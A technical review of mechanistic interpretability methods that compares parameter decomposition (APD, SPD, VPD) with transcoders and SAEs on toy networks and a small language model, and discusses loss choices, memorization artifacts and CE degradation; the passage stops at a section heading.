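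They say they were originally unsure which answer was right, but now think that APD's split of $W_{\text{out}}$ was a mistake caused by a badly chosen number of active components. Their evidence is that SPD's neuron contributions match the network more closely, that its importances do not mix in secondary features, and that the result fits a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time. Bushnaq later gave the theoretical reason in an online discussion. Reading each function's result out of the neurons separately adds a lot of noise, so a network usually does best to use $W_{\text{out}}$ as one global map. Bushnaq had assumed the opposite in an earlier construction, until the researcher Linda Linsefors corrected it.

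SPD's decomposition also depends on its settings. If the importance penalty is too weak, a single feature activates many subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$. If it is too strong, $W_{\text{out}}$ splits into roughly one subcomponent per feature, which is close to the result reported for APD, but the importances fall well below 1 and the reconstruction error rises. The penalty's strength matters because $W_{\text{out}}$ can be cut into 100 pieces that each write to a single output. When only feature 1 is active, the other 99 pieces just add small unwanted signals to their own outputs. Whether those pieces count as important depends on how exactly the decomposition must reproduce the signals.

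The agreement on $W_{\text{in}}$ is weaker evidence than it looks. A critic of SPD pointed out that 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent. There are therefore vectors $d_i$ that each pick out one feature and ignore the others, so that $d_i^{\top}r = x_i$. For every input that the network can receive,

$$W_{\text{in}}\,r=\sum_{i=1}^{100}(W_{\text{in}}e_i)\,(d_i^{\top}r).$$

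This split has 100 rank-one pieces, each of which outputs zero unless its own feature is active. It exists for any $W_{\text{in}}$, including an untrained one. Bushnaq accepted the algebra but noted that the features still interfere once they reach the 50 neurons. SPD deserves credit for finding the split without being told the directions, but the split would exist whether or not the network computes in superposition.

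### Spreading a function over several layers

Both teams also trained deeper versions, because a real network may spread one computation across several layers. Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two MLP layers of 25. APD again found components for the individual functions, each using neurons in both layers, but more components combined two functions than in the one-layer model.

SPD decomposed both the two-layer network and a network with three layers of 17 neurons that computes 102 functions. APD was too sensitive to its settings to decompose networks deeper than two layers. In both networks, SPD found one piece of the input weights for each feature, spread over all the layers. It also found one large block for the output weights, with rank 50 in the first network and 51 in the second.

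Each SPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so SPD does not show which subcomponents in different layers belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by feature, which was easy because they already knew the features. The results varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were slightly too large, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues did not understand.

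### The mixing term

In June 2025, the month of the SPD paper, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to a flaw in its design. Heimersheim supervised the work. The flaw is in the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, so reading the residual stream along $e_i$ returns $x_i$ plus a little of every other feature. To get the right answer, the MLP layer has to cancel this error as well as compute the ReLU. Its real target is

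$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_{j}M_{ij}x_j,\qquad M_{ij}=-\,e_i^{\top}e_j\quad\text{for } i\neq j.$$

The second term mixes the features linearly, and $M$ is the *mixing matrix*.

Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 whenever that feature is active, so the naive solution, which ignores half of the features, averages 1/12, or about 0.083. The original network reached about 0.06. Bhagat and colleagues trained plain one-layer networks on the same task with different amounts of mixing. Without mixing, no network beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. The loss fell almost linearly as the mixing increased, and the advantage over the naive solution was largest when the entries of $M$ had a typical size of about 0.03, which is roughly how much random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions overlap.

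Bhagat and colleagues tested whether mixing only helps training find a clever solution that also works without mixing. They trained a network with mixing, then continued training without it. The loss immediately jumped to the naive level or above.

A rough linear picture helps explain why the extra error term makes the task easier. Fifty neurons can cover only about half of the 100 input directions. If the target is equally large along every direction, the loss is the same whichever half the network leaves out. Mixing makes the target larger along some directions and smaller along others, so the network can cover the large ones and lose less on the rest. Consistent with this, the trained neurons read and write mostly within the 50 directions where $M$ is largest.

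Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism. A network they built directly from $M$, without training, also beat the naive solution but did worse than the trained one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that the curves come from single runs, without error bars. The main finding is still hard to dispute, since the advantage disappears without the mixing.

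It also changes how to read the disagreement over $W_{\text{out}}$. If the network gets its low loss by fitting the mixing term, then the small signals that one feature sends to the other 99 outputs are part of what it learned to produce. A decomposition that drops these signals to obtain 100 tidy pieces leaves out some of what the network computes. This favours SPD's single block, though for a different reason from the one Bushnaq and colleagues gave. Bushnaq agreed that the model was a poorer testbed than they had hoped.

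### Training on the fourth power of the error

Removing the residual connection removes the mixing, but a network trained in the ordinary way then learns the naive solution. Bushnaq suggested a task or loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took up the idea and trained the network on the average fourth power of the error instead of the square.

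Suppose, for example, that a network can either make an error of 1 on half of its outputs and none on the others, or an error of 0.75 on all of them. The first solution has the lower average squared error (0.50 versus 0.56), but the second has the lower average fourth-power error (0.32 versus 0.50).

As expected, the network trained on squared error had almost no error on half of the features and ignored the others, while the network trained on the fourth power of the error had nearly the same error on all 100. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was 28 times that of the trained network. Because the target has no mixing, only shared neurons can explain the gap.

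Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does it. Each feature has a *codeword*, a set of five to seven neurons that it switches on. The weights from a feature to its codeword neurons are about 0.34, and its weights to the other neurons are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features, but two codewords share only about half a neuron on average.

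If one feature has the value 0.5 and the rest are zero, its codeword neurons receive about 0.17 each. The others receive about −0.01, which ReLU turns into zero. The output matrix then maps this pattern to about 0.4 at that feature's output. The result falls short of 0.5 because the network scales every output down by about a fifth, which reduces how much features with overlapping codewords leak into one another's outputs. If the feature has the value −0.5, its codeword neurons receive −0.17 and stay off, so the output stays close to the correct value of zero.

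The output matrix is almost exactly a scaled copy of the input matrix's *pseudoinverse*, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the input matrix. The cosine similarity between the output matrix and this pseudoinverse is 0.996.

Two tests support this account. For every pair of features with codewords of the same length, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron activations that the first feature produces and placed them on the second feature's codeword neurons. The largest output was always the second feature's, so the network identifies a feature by which neurons are on. They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output matrix. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the original. When they used codewords of their own design, with five neurons per feature and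 as little overlap as possible, the loss was 1.12 times the original. Some details remain unexplained, such as why the weights within a codeword vary.

The code resembles one that Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proposed on theoretical grounds in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Their proofs concern the logical operation AND on true-or-false inputs, so they do not cover this network, which handles continuous values. The network is still a much better test case than the original. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version with the random directions in 1,000 dimensions and found the same solution, so a method tested on that version would still have to find the feature directions.

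No one seems to have published an APD, SPD or VPD decomposition of this network yet. $W_{\text{out}}$ will again be the difficult part to decompose. With one positive feature active, only about six neurons are on, and the output weights of the other 44 have no effect. A split into one piece per neuron therefore needs about six important pieces. A split into one piece per output needs only one, but it omits the leakage into the other outputs. A single block, like the one SPD found for the original network, needs all 50 ranks. The best decomposition therefore depends on how a method trades error against sparsity, even when the mechanism is known.

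### What a transcoder with 100 latents would report

There also appears to be no published run of a transcoder on any version of this layer. For the fourth-power network with random directions, the likely result is easy to work out. Its neurons have no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output, and for a single feature with a positive value

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i e_i)=x_i\,W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}e_i).$$

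One latent can reproduce this exactly if it reads along $d_i$ and writes along $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}e_i)$. With 100 such latents, the transcoder would also be nearly right when several positive features are active, because their codewords barely overlap. Its errors would be largest when a positive and a negative feature share a neuron and partly cancel there. It would do worse on the original network, because the mixing term makes the layer respond to negative values too, and these latents are inactive for those values. A skip connection could remove some of this additional error.

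The transcoder would therefore have 100 units, each of which takes in one feature and outputs its ReLU. It would be hard to find a better summary of what the layer achieves, and this one is simpler than any description of $W_{\text{out}}$ that SPD could give. But a transcoder for a layer with 100 neurons, one for each function, would have the same units, so we can't tell from them whether the network computes in superposition. The experimenter also chose the number 100, so finding 100 units would not be a discovery.

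SPD's pieces of $W_{\text{in}}$ contain the codewords, since $W_{\text{in}}e_i$ lists how strongly feature $i$ drives each neuron. Someone with a trained transcoder could calculate the same thing by multiplying each latent's direction by the original $W_{\text{in}}$, but the information would come from the original weights rather than the transcoder. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can be written as a form of parameter decomposition, but on this layer its latents would still map inputs to outputs without going through the 50 shared neurons.

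### Sixty-four circuits in eight groups

The dispute about what training produced doesn't apply to the ping pong model, because its designer wrote the weights by hand. In *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025), Gibson divides a network's neurons into blocks. The input contains some data and the names of two blocks. The data starts in the first block, and the next layer moves it to the second, while a large negative bias switches off every other block. The layer after that moves it back. Each pair of blocks can have its own weights for these moves, so eight blocks give 64 pairs and 64 separate circuits. Only one circuit runs at a time, without error.

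The network with 64 rank-one circuits from the VPD paper, which Bushnaq and colleagues use to motivate the frequency penalty, is a version of this model with 21 neurons per layer. The eight circuits in each group share the same starting neurons or the same target neurons. If the eight circuits of a group all read along the same direction $v$, their sum is

$$u_1v^{\top}+u_2v^{\top}+\dots+u_8v^{\top}=(u_1+u_2+\dots+u_8)\,v^{\top},$$

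which is again a rank-one matrix and so a legitimate subcomponent. It does no harm to leave all eight switched on together, because the negative bias silences the seven that the input doesn't call for.

VPD's importance penalty is the same for the 64 separate subcomponents and the eight merged ones, because exactly one subcomponent is important on each input in both cases. Both sets also pass the ablation test, but each merged subcomponent performs eight unrelated computations.

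This is an argument about what VPD would do, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't report running VPD on the model. They did see signs of the problem in language models, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along their reading direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

### What a recovery score can mean here

A merged solution to the ping pong model would get a poor recovery score. If the eight circuits in a group write to separate neurons with equal strength, the merged piece has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35, with each of them. The score would show a failure that the importance penalty and the reconstruction error do not detect, because the 64 circuits it uses for comparison are known from the model's construction and do not depend on any decomposition method.

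The compressed-computation network has no such independent answer for $W_{\text{out}}$. APD does well and SPD fails if the answer key has 100 output mechanisms, and the reverse is true if it has one block. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the one-block key partly because SPD had found it. They had other reasons, and the mixing term gives another, but SPD's result can't also count as evidence that SPD recovers true mechanisms. The key for $W_{\text{in}}$ is not in dispute, and the good match shows that both methods can find 100 hidden directions without being told them. This is a useful test of whether training works, but the result would have been the same if the network had shared its neurons in a completely different way.

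The fourth-power network is a fairer test because its codewords come from inspecting the weights and swapping activations rather than from a decomposition. A method could be scored meaningfully there on whether it returns the right five to seven neurons for each feature. For the output matrix, testers will have to specify beforehand how much leakage a decomposition may leave out, since whether the correct number of pieces is one, six or fifty depends on that choice.

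## Small known computations that transcoders reproduce by other means

The compressed-computation network leaves room for argument about its true mechanisms. Olah studied a layer that leaves none. It outputs the absolute value of every number in its input, and two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer. In the training data, each $x_i$ had a fixed probability of taking a random value between −1 and 1, and was otherwise zero. The transcoder learned almost exactly the two expected units for each input, one for positive values and one for negative.

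### One repeated data point

Olah then changed the data and left the layer alone. A fixed share of the inputs now consisted of a single point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. When this share was 5%, the transcoder learned an extra unit:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

For example, when $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the unit has an activation of 1 on $p$, since $p\cdot p=3$, and outputs exactly $p$. It stays off whenever the first three inputs add up to 2 or less. The absolute-value layer has no unit like this and processes $p$ like any other input.

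The new unit is useful because it replaces the three active units that the ordinary solution needs on $p$. Those three units then have to stay off on $p$, or the first three outputs would be 2 instead of 1. Olah found that they had rotated to achieve this. For instance, the unit for $x_1$ could read $x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3$, which is zero on $p$ and still correct when $x_1$ is the only active input. But memorizing $p$ this way can make the output wrong on other inputs. If all three units rotate like this, the input $(0.8, 0.4, 0)$ produces $(0.6, 0, 0)$ instead of $(0.8, 0.4, 0)$.

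Two conditions have to hold before such a unit appears: the training data must repeat a point, and the training loss must reward sparse activations. Olah varied both and found that their product controls the effect, so a strong sparsity penalty can make up for rare repetition. To measure memorization, Olah took each unit's contribution $c$ to the output on $p$ and calculated

$$m=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(c\cdot\hat p-\max_{j\le3}c_j\bigr),\qquad \hat p=p/\sqrt3 .$$

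A unit that outputs $p$ scores $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73. A unit that outputs only the first coordinate scores zero.

Both conditions are common. Web text repeats some passages, such as software licences, many times, and every sparse dictionary has some form of sparsity pressure. However, Olah presented the result as an informal note that deserves low confidence. The result also depends on a penalty that roughly counts active units. With the usual $L_1$ penalty, the transcoders were messier and used spare capacity for duplicate units.

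### Matching derivatives

On $p$ itself, the transcoder's output is correct, so the reconstruction error can't reveal the problem. The derivatives can. A layer's *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For the first three coordinates near $p$, the true layer and the data-point unit (again with $\lambda=1$) have the Jacobians

$$J_{\text{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
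J_{\text{unit}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the true layer, the first output depends only on the first input. In the transcoder, it depends equally on all three.

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, each Jacobian has about 590,000 entries per token, which makes the direct calculation very expensive. A random vector $v$ gives the same penalty on average:

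$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{T}}\|_F^2=K\,\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{T}}v\|_2^2 ,$$

where $J_{\text{T}}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian and $K$ is a constant. This only requires comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small random nudge. With the penalty in place, the data-point unit disappeared, although the three ordinary units remained slightly rotated.

Training can also lower this penalty on Jacobian mismatch without fixing the mechanism. A unit with large weights and a very negative bias has large derivatives but is rarely active, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah saw this happen and found that a sparsity penalty closer to a true count of active units reduces it. Superposition is a separate problem. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large singular value for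 that feature and nine small ones for other things the neurons help represent. A perfect match isn't the right goal, because the transcoder would also reproduce the interference from those nine.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of MLP layers and their transcoders in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, and got about 0.3. Nearly all of the agreement came from latents that closely copy a single neuron, which reached the same 0.3 on their own. The remaining latents reached only about 0.05. Interference from superposition may explain part of the overall gap, but a latent that captured a feature spread over ten neurons should still match the one large singular value. The low score of the remaining latents suggests that most of them don't. The measurement covers only derivatives, so it doesn't show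 how these latents behave under larger interventions.

### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong without any repeated point. The warning that they turn several steps into one-step shortcuts rests on a network that a small team wired by hand during a one-week research sprint. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, or (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer has four neurons:

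$$\begin{aligned}e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).\end{aligned}$$

The second layer has one:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The same goes for $c$ and $d$. The sum is therefore 2 when both pairs differ, so $i$ is 1. Otherwise the sum is at most 1, so $i$ is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

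The team trained a PLT and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents available per layer. Both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The PLT's second layer read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and was active only when the answer was true, as in the original. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used no second-layer latents. Four of its eight working first-layer latents each responded to one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four responded when a pair was equal and cancelled the corresponding outputs.

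The CLT is a lookup table, but an intervention on the original network shows that the network does not work this way. Blocking the signal from the first layer to the second prevents the network from computing $i$. If the CLT were right, this would make no difference, because the first layer would write $i$ directly.

The CLT's training loss favours the shortcut because it adds little or no penalty when an active latent writes to further layers. In a TopK CLT, extra decoder vectors add no penalty. In the common alternative, the sparsity penalty depends on the length of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Four vectors of length 1 then add a penalty of 2 (the square root of 4), whereas four separate latents would add 4. The team suggested penalising each vector separately but had not tried it. A reader who had experimented with this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little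 change in how active latents were spread over the layers.

Readers also questioned how much the result matters. One argued that an unfaithful circuit is only a problem if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test on values other than 1 and −1, which the team had not run. The team replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. The result also may not hold for larger input sets. A lookup table for 16 possible inputs is small, but 30 binary inputs have about a billion combinations, which could force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps.

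Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion, but less directly. The team's CLT for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. In CLTs for two other small models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The team also compared PLT and CLT explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase in the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The PLTs included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence. The CLT had no equivalent latents, and its explanation suggested pure memorization. No one knows the true circuit, so the CLT could be right.

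### Recovering the neurons of a Sparse Transformer

Transcoders do much better than SAEs on a language model whose units are part of its design. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories, with MLP layers that compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 are active on each token. The layer's output is a sum of eight columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, called value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The neurons are fairly easy to interpret. Given a written description of a neuron, GPT-4o-mini could tell examples that activate it from examples that don't with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

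Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active, the same as the layer itself. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output, which was also the transcoder's target. They computed the mean max cosine similarity between the true value vectors and the learned decoder vectors, and repeated the comparison with other sparsity settings. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

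| Sparsity setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries), 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

In the first setting, the transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was also 3.8 times lower. This is surprising because the SAE had the easier task, since it received its target as input and its possible solutions included a dictionary of the true value vectors. Korznikov and colleagues explain that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but unrelated to the computation, while a transcoder must reproduce the layer's behaviour across its inputs.

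The test is close to a best case for the transcoder, which has the same form as the layer and could in principle copy it exactly. This matching form doesn't explain the transcoder's advantage over SAEs, because the ranking stayed the same in settings where the forms differed. Even in this test, the transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error below 1% while using many units that differ from the real neurons. Its input directions had an average similarity of only 0.564 with the true ones, compared with about 0.23 for 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions.

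Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary MLP to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The copy had the same design and number of neurons as the original, and it left only 2.3% of the variance in the output unexplained. Yet only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in the copy at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, and 52.2% did at 0.9. Training a model to match a layer's output therefore constrains its weights only loosely, even when it could reproduce the original weights exactly.

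### What a masked copy of the weights cannot contain

Parameter decomposition keeps the original neurons, so it doesn't have to rediscover them. Bushnaq and colleagues make this a central argument for the approach. A transcoder has a different functional form from the network, which makes it hard to relate the transcoder's units to the network's weights or to predict how the network will behave on other data.

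The absolute-value layer gives a concrete case. With $n$ inputs, it has $2n$ neurons and no biases:

$$y=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

Parameter decomposition replaces each matrix with a masked sum of its pieces. Masking can change a neuron's input weights, but it can't add a neuron or a bias. For any fixed set of masks, multiplying the input by 0.6 therefore multiplies the output by 0.6. The data-point unit doesn't scale this way. In the earlier example, it outputs $p$ on $p$, but on $0.6p$ its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.8-2)=0$. It needs an extra neuron with a bias of −2, which no masked copy of the original weights contains.

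The same reasoning applies to the Boolean network. Its only route to the final answer runs through the second-layer neuron, so a decomposition can't treat that neuron's weights as unimportant. If some pieces of the first layer wrote the answer directly and other pieces cancelled them in the total, the result would depend on whether the second-layer neuron was on or off, and VPD's ablation test would detect that.

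A correct decomposition of the Sparse Transformer is easy to write down, with one piece per neuron in each matrix. Scaling down an inactive neuron's input weights can't bring it into the top eight, so at most eight pieces per matrix matter on any token. This doesn't show that training would find this decomposition.

A unit for a single data point can be correct, because some networks memorize. In the online discussion of SPD, a critic asked about a network that stores many known word pairs. Bushnaq expected SPD to find one piece of the input matrix for each pair, active only on that pair. Parameter decomposition should therefore be able to distinguish points the network memorized from points that merely occur often in the data, which a transcoder's data-point units can't do.

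This is still only an argument, because no one appears to have published a parameter decomposition of the absolute-value layer, the Boolean network or the Sparse Transformer.

### How repetition could still distort parameter components

The argument holds for fixed masks, but importances change from one input to the next and could substitute for the missing bias. The ablation test would still detect a simple lookup-table piece for $p$.

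A cleverer arrangement would pass. In the absolute-value layer, the weights from the first three inputs to their positive neurons form an identity matrix, which can be split up like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\end{pmatrix}
=x_1\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}
+(x_2-x_1)\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}
+(x_3-x_1)\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each term is a rank-one piece, and the sum is exact. On $p$, the second and third pieces output zero, so masking them has no effect and only the first piece is important. The ordinary split, with one piece per input, needs three pieces on $p$. When $x_1$ is the only active input, however, all three new pieces are important, while the ordinary split needs only one. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the new split is sparser overall as long as $x_1$ is active without the other two in less than roughly 5% of cases.

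Repetition and sparsity pressure, the two conditions that produce Olah's data-point unit, could therefore also distort a parameter decomposition. The error would be milder than the transcoder's because, although one piece would write the pattern $p$ unnecessarily, the three pieces together would still compute the right answer on every input.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report a related effect in the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Their method decomposes only the mechanisms the model needs for a chosen set of inputs. For the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", it found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same text. One reason they give is that subcomponents in the same matrix can merge into one if they are always active together at constant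 strength. The inputs in $p$ are also active together at constant strength whenever $p$ occurs.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested their method on a toy network that copies a number from the prompt. During training, they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers at a time, so that each layer learned to do the copying alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. Its sparsity penalty favors using only one of the two mechanisms, and the ablation test doesn't detect the omission because the output stays correct whether the other is on or off. They note that full decompositions have not solved this problem either.

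## A four-layer language model: output loss when the MLP layers are replaced

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced parts of a small language model with VPD subcomponents or transcoder latents and measured how much its predictions got worse. They couldn't score the decompositions against the model's true mechanisms, because no one knows what those are.

### The model and its decomposition

The model has 67 million parameters. About 39 million are in the embedding matrix, which turns each of 50,277 possible tokens into a vector of 768 numbers and turns the final vector back into a prediction. The other 28 million are in four layers, each with six attention heads and an MLP layer of 3,072 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, leaving out copyrighted material. Its cross-entropy loss on held-out text is 2.71, so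 it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7%.

VPD did not decompose the embedding matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 9,728 subcomponents for the two MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each layer, or 38,912 across all 24 matrices. At the end of training, 9,972 were still in use, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. On an average token, 205 subcomponents have a causal importance above zero, which is 2.1% of those in use, or between eight and nine per matrix. The second layer has 848 subcomponents in use, of which 19 have a causal importance above zero on an average token, while the last layer has 3,472 in use, of which 92 do.

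### Three ways of counting active units

A subcomponent of an MLP matrix consists of one vector with 768 entries and one with 3,072. A PLT latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, each with 768 entries. A CLT latent has an extra decoder vector for every later layer. Ignoring biases, their sizes are:

| Unit | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix | 768 + 3,072 | 3,840 |
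| PLT latent | 768 + 768 | 1,536 |
| CLT latent in the first layer | 768 + 4 × 768 | 3,840 |
| CLT latent in the last layer | 768 + 768 | 1,536 |

A subcomponent is therefore 2.5 times as large as a PLT latent and the same size as a first-layer CLT latent. It also does less on its own, because an MLP layer has two matrices and VPD needs active subcomponents in both. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted the active units per module (one transcoder layer or one weight matrix), all the active units that help produce one MLP layer's output, and the total number of parameters in the active units.

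Suppose a transcoder has $k$ active latents in every layer, and VPD has $n$ active subcomponents in every MLP matrix. The three counts then come to:

| Count | PLT | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per module | $k$ | $k$ | $n$ |
| Units per MLP output, on average | $k$ | $2.5k$ | $2n$ |
| Active parameters in all four MLP layers | $6{,}144k$ | $10{,}752k$ | $30{,}720n$ |

The CLT figure of $2.5k$ is an average over layers, since the first layer's output depends on $k$ latents and the last layer's on $4k$. With 16 active latents per layer, a set of PLTs has 98,304 active parameters. VPD reaches the same total with 3.2 active subcomponents per matrix, so matching the methods by active parameters allows VPD a fifth as many active subcomponents per matrix as matching them by active units per module.

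None of the counts includes the transformer that predicts VPD's causal importances, although the parameter count does include the encoder vectors that do the same job in a transcoder. By a rough calculation, this transformer has about 500 million parameters, several times as many as the model it helps explain. It can also use tokens after the current one, which neither the target model nor a transcoder can do. The counts therefore measure how many parts an explanation of a token contains, but not the computation needed to select them.

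All three counts are also averages over tokens, so they favour decompositions whose parts are rarely needed. In the comments on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the online announcement of VPD, one reader worried that the most important circuits might be useful on many tokens. A member of the VPD team replied that the method can find such circuits. For example, two subcomponents, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, capture how an attention layer attends to the previous token, and both are important on almost every token. But the team member conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

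### Transcoders trained one layer at a time

Bushnaq and colleagues trained PLTs and CLTs in the usual way, to match the output of each MLP layer. The dictionaries had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 active per layer on average. They then replaced all four MLP layers at once, left the attention layers unchanged, and measured the CE degradation. At equal sparsity, VPD had lower degradation whichever of the three counts was used to measure sparsity. Its lead on the parameter count is the most impressive, because that count is the least favorable to VPD.

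Only VPD was trained on the final predictions, which the test measures, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders. The VPD run also processed about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder run.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a replacement for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B can match the layers' outputs less well than transcoders do and still preserve the model's predictions better. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the others to zero. This alone did worse than transcoders on both measures. They then trained one additional matrix to correct the output of the remaining neurons. This brought the KL divergence from the original model's predictions below that of transcoders, although the match to the layers' outputs was still much worse. Adding more trainable terms improved that match but not the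 predictions. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn does not affect the model's behaviour.

Their correction matrix was trained partly on KL divergence, so the neurons had the same kind of advantage over the transcoders that VPD has in the four-layer model. Still, the result suggests that a large part of VPD's lead could come from its training loss.

### Training every method on the final output

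To remove this difference, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new PLTs and CLTs on the KL divergence between the original and the modified model's predictions, as in VPD. This required a choice that doesn't come up in layer-by-layer training. When several layers are replaced at once, the errors of one transcoder change the residual stream that later ones read. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three modes:

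- In *error-propagating* mode, each transcoder reads the modified residual stream, including the errors of earlier transcoders.
- In *clean-input* mode, each transcoder reads the residual stream that the original model would have produced at that point.
- In *single-layer* mode, one transcoder replaces one MLP layer, and the other three MLP layers stay as they were.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders in one mode and evaluated them in all three. A replacement that computed exactly what each MLP layer computes would have no errors to pass on, so it would score the same in every mode. The table gives the CE degradation for PLTs and for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern for CLTs.

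| Method | Training mode | Evaluation | CE degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs | Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.23 with 16 active, 0.18 with 32 |
| PLTs | Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| PLTs | Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| PLTs | Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| PLTs | Single-layer | Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| PLTs | Single-layer | All four layers replaced | 0.56 to 0.99 |
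| VPD | Random and adversarial masks | Any of the three modes | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders are tested in the mode they were trained in. In clean-input mode, PLTs with 16 active latents have a degradation of 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. The typical probability of the correct token falls by about 21% with the PLTs and 34% with VPD. In error-propagating mode, the best PLTs perform about as well as VPD, and in single-layer mode PLTs are clearly better.

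The same transcoders are close to useless in the wrong mode, where a degradation of 3.5 reduces the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 0.2%. VPD's scores hardly change between modes.

### Why transcoders learn to correct one another

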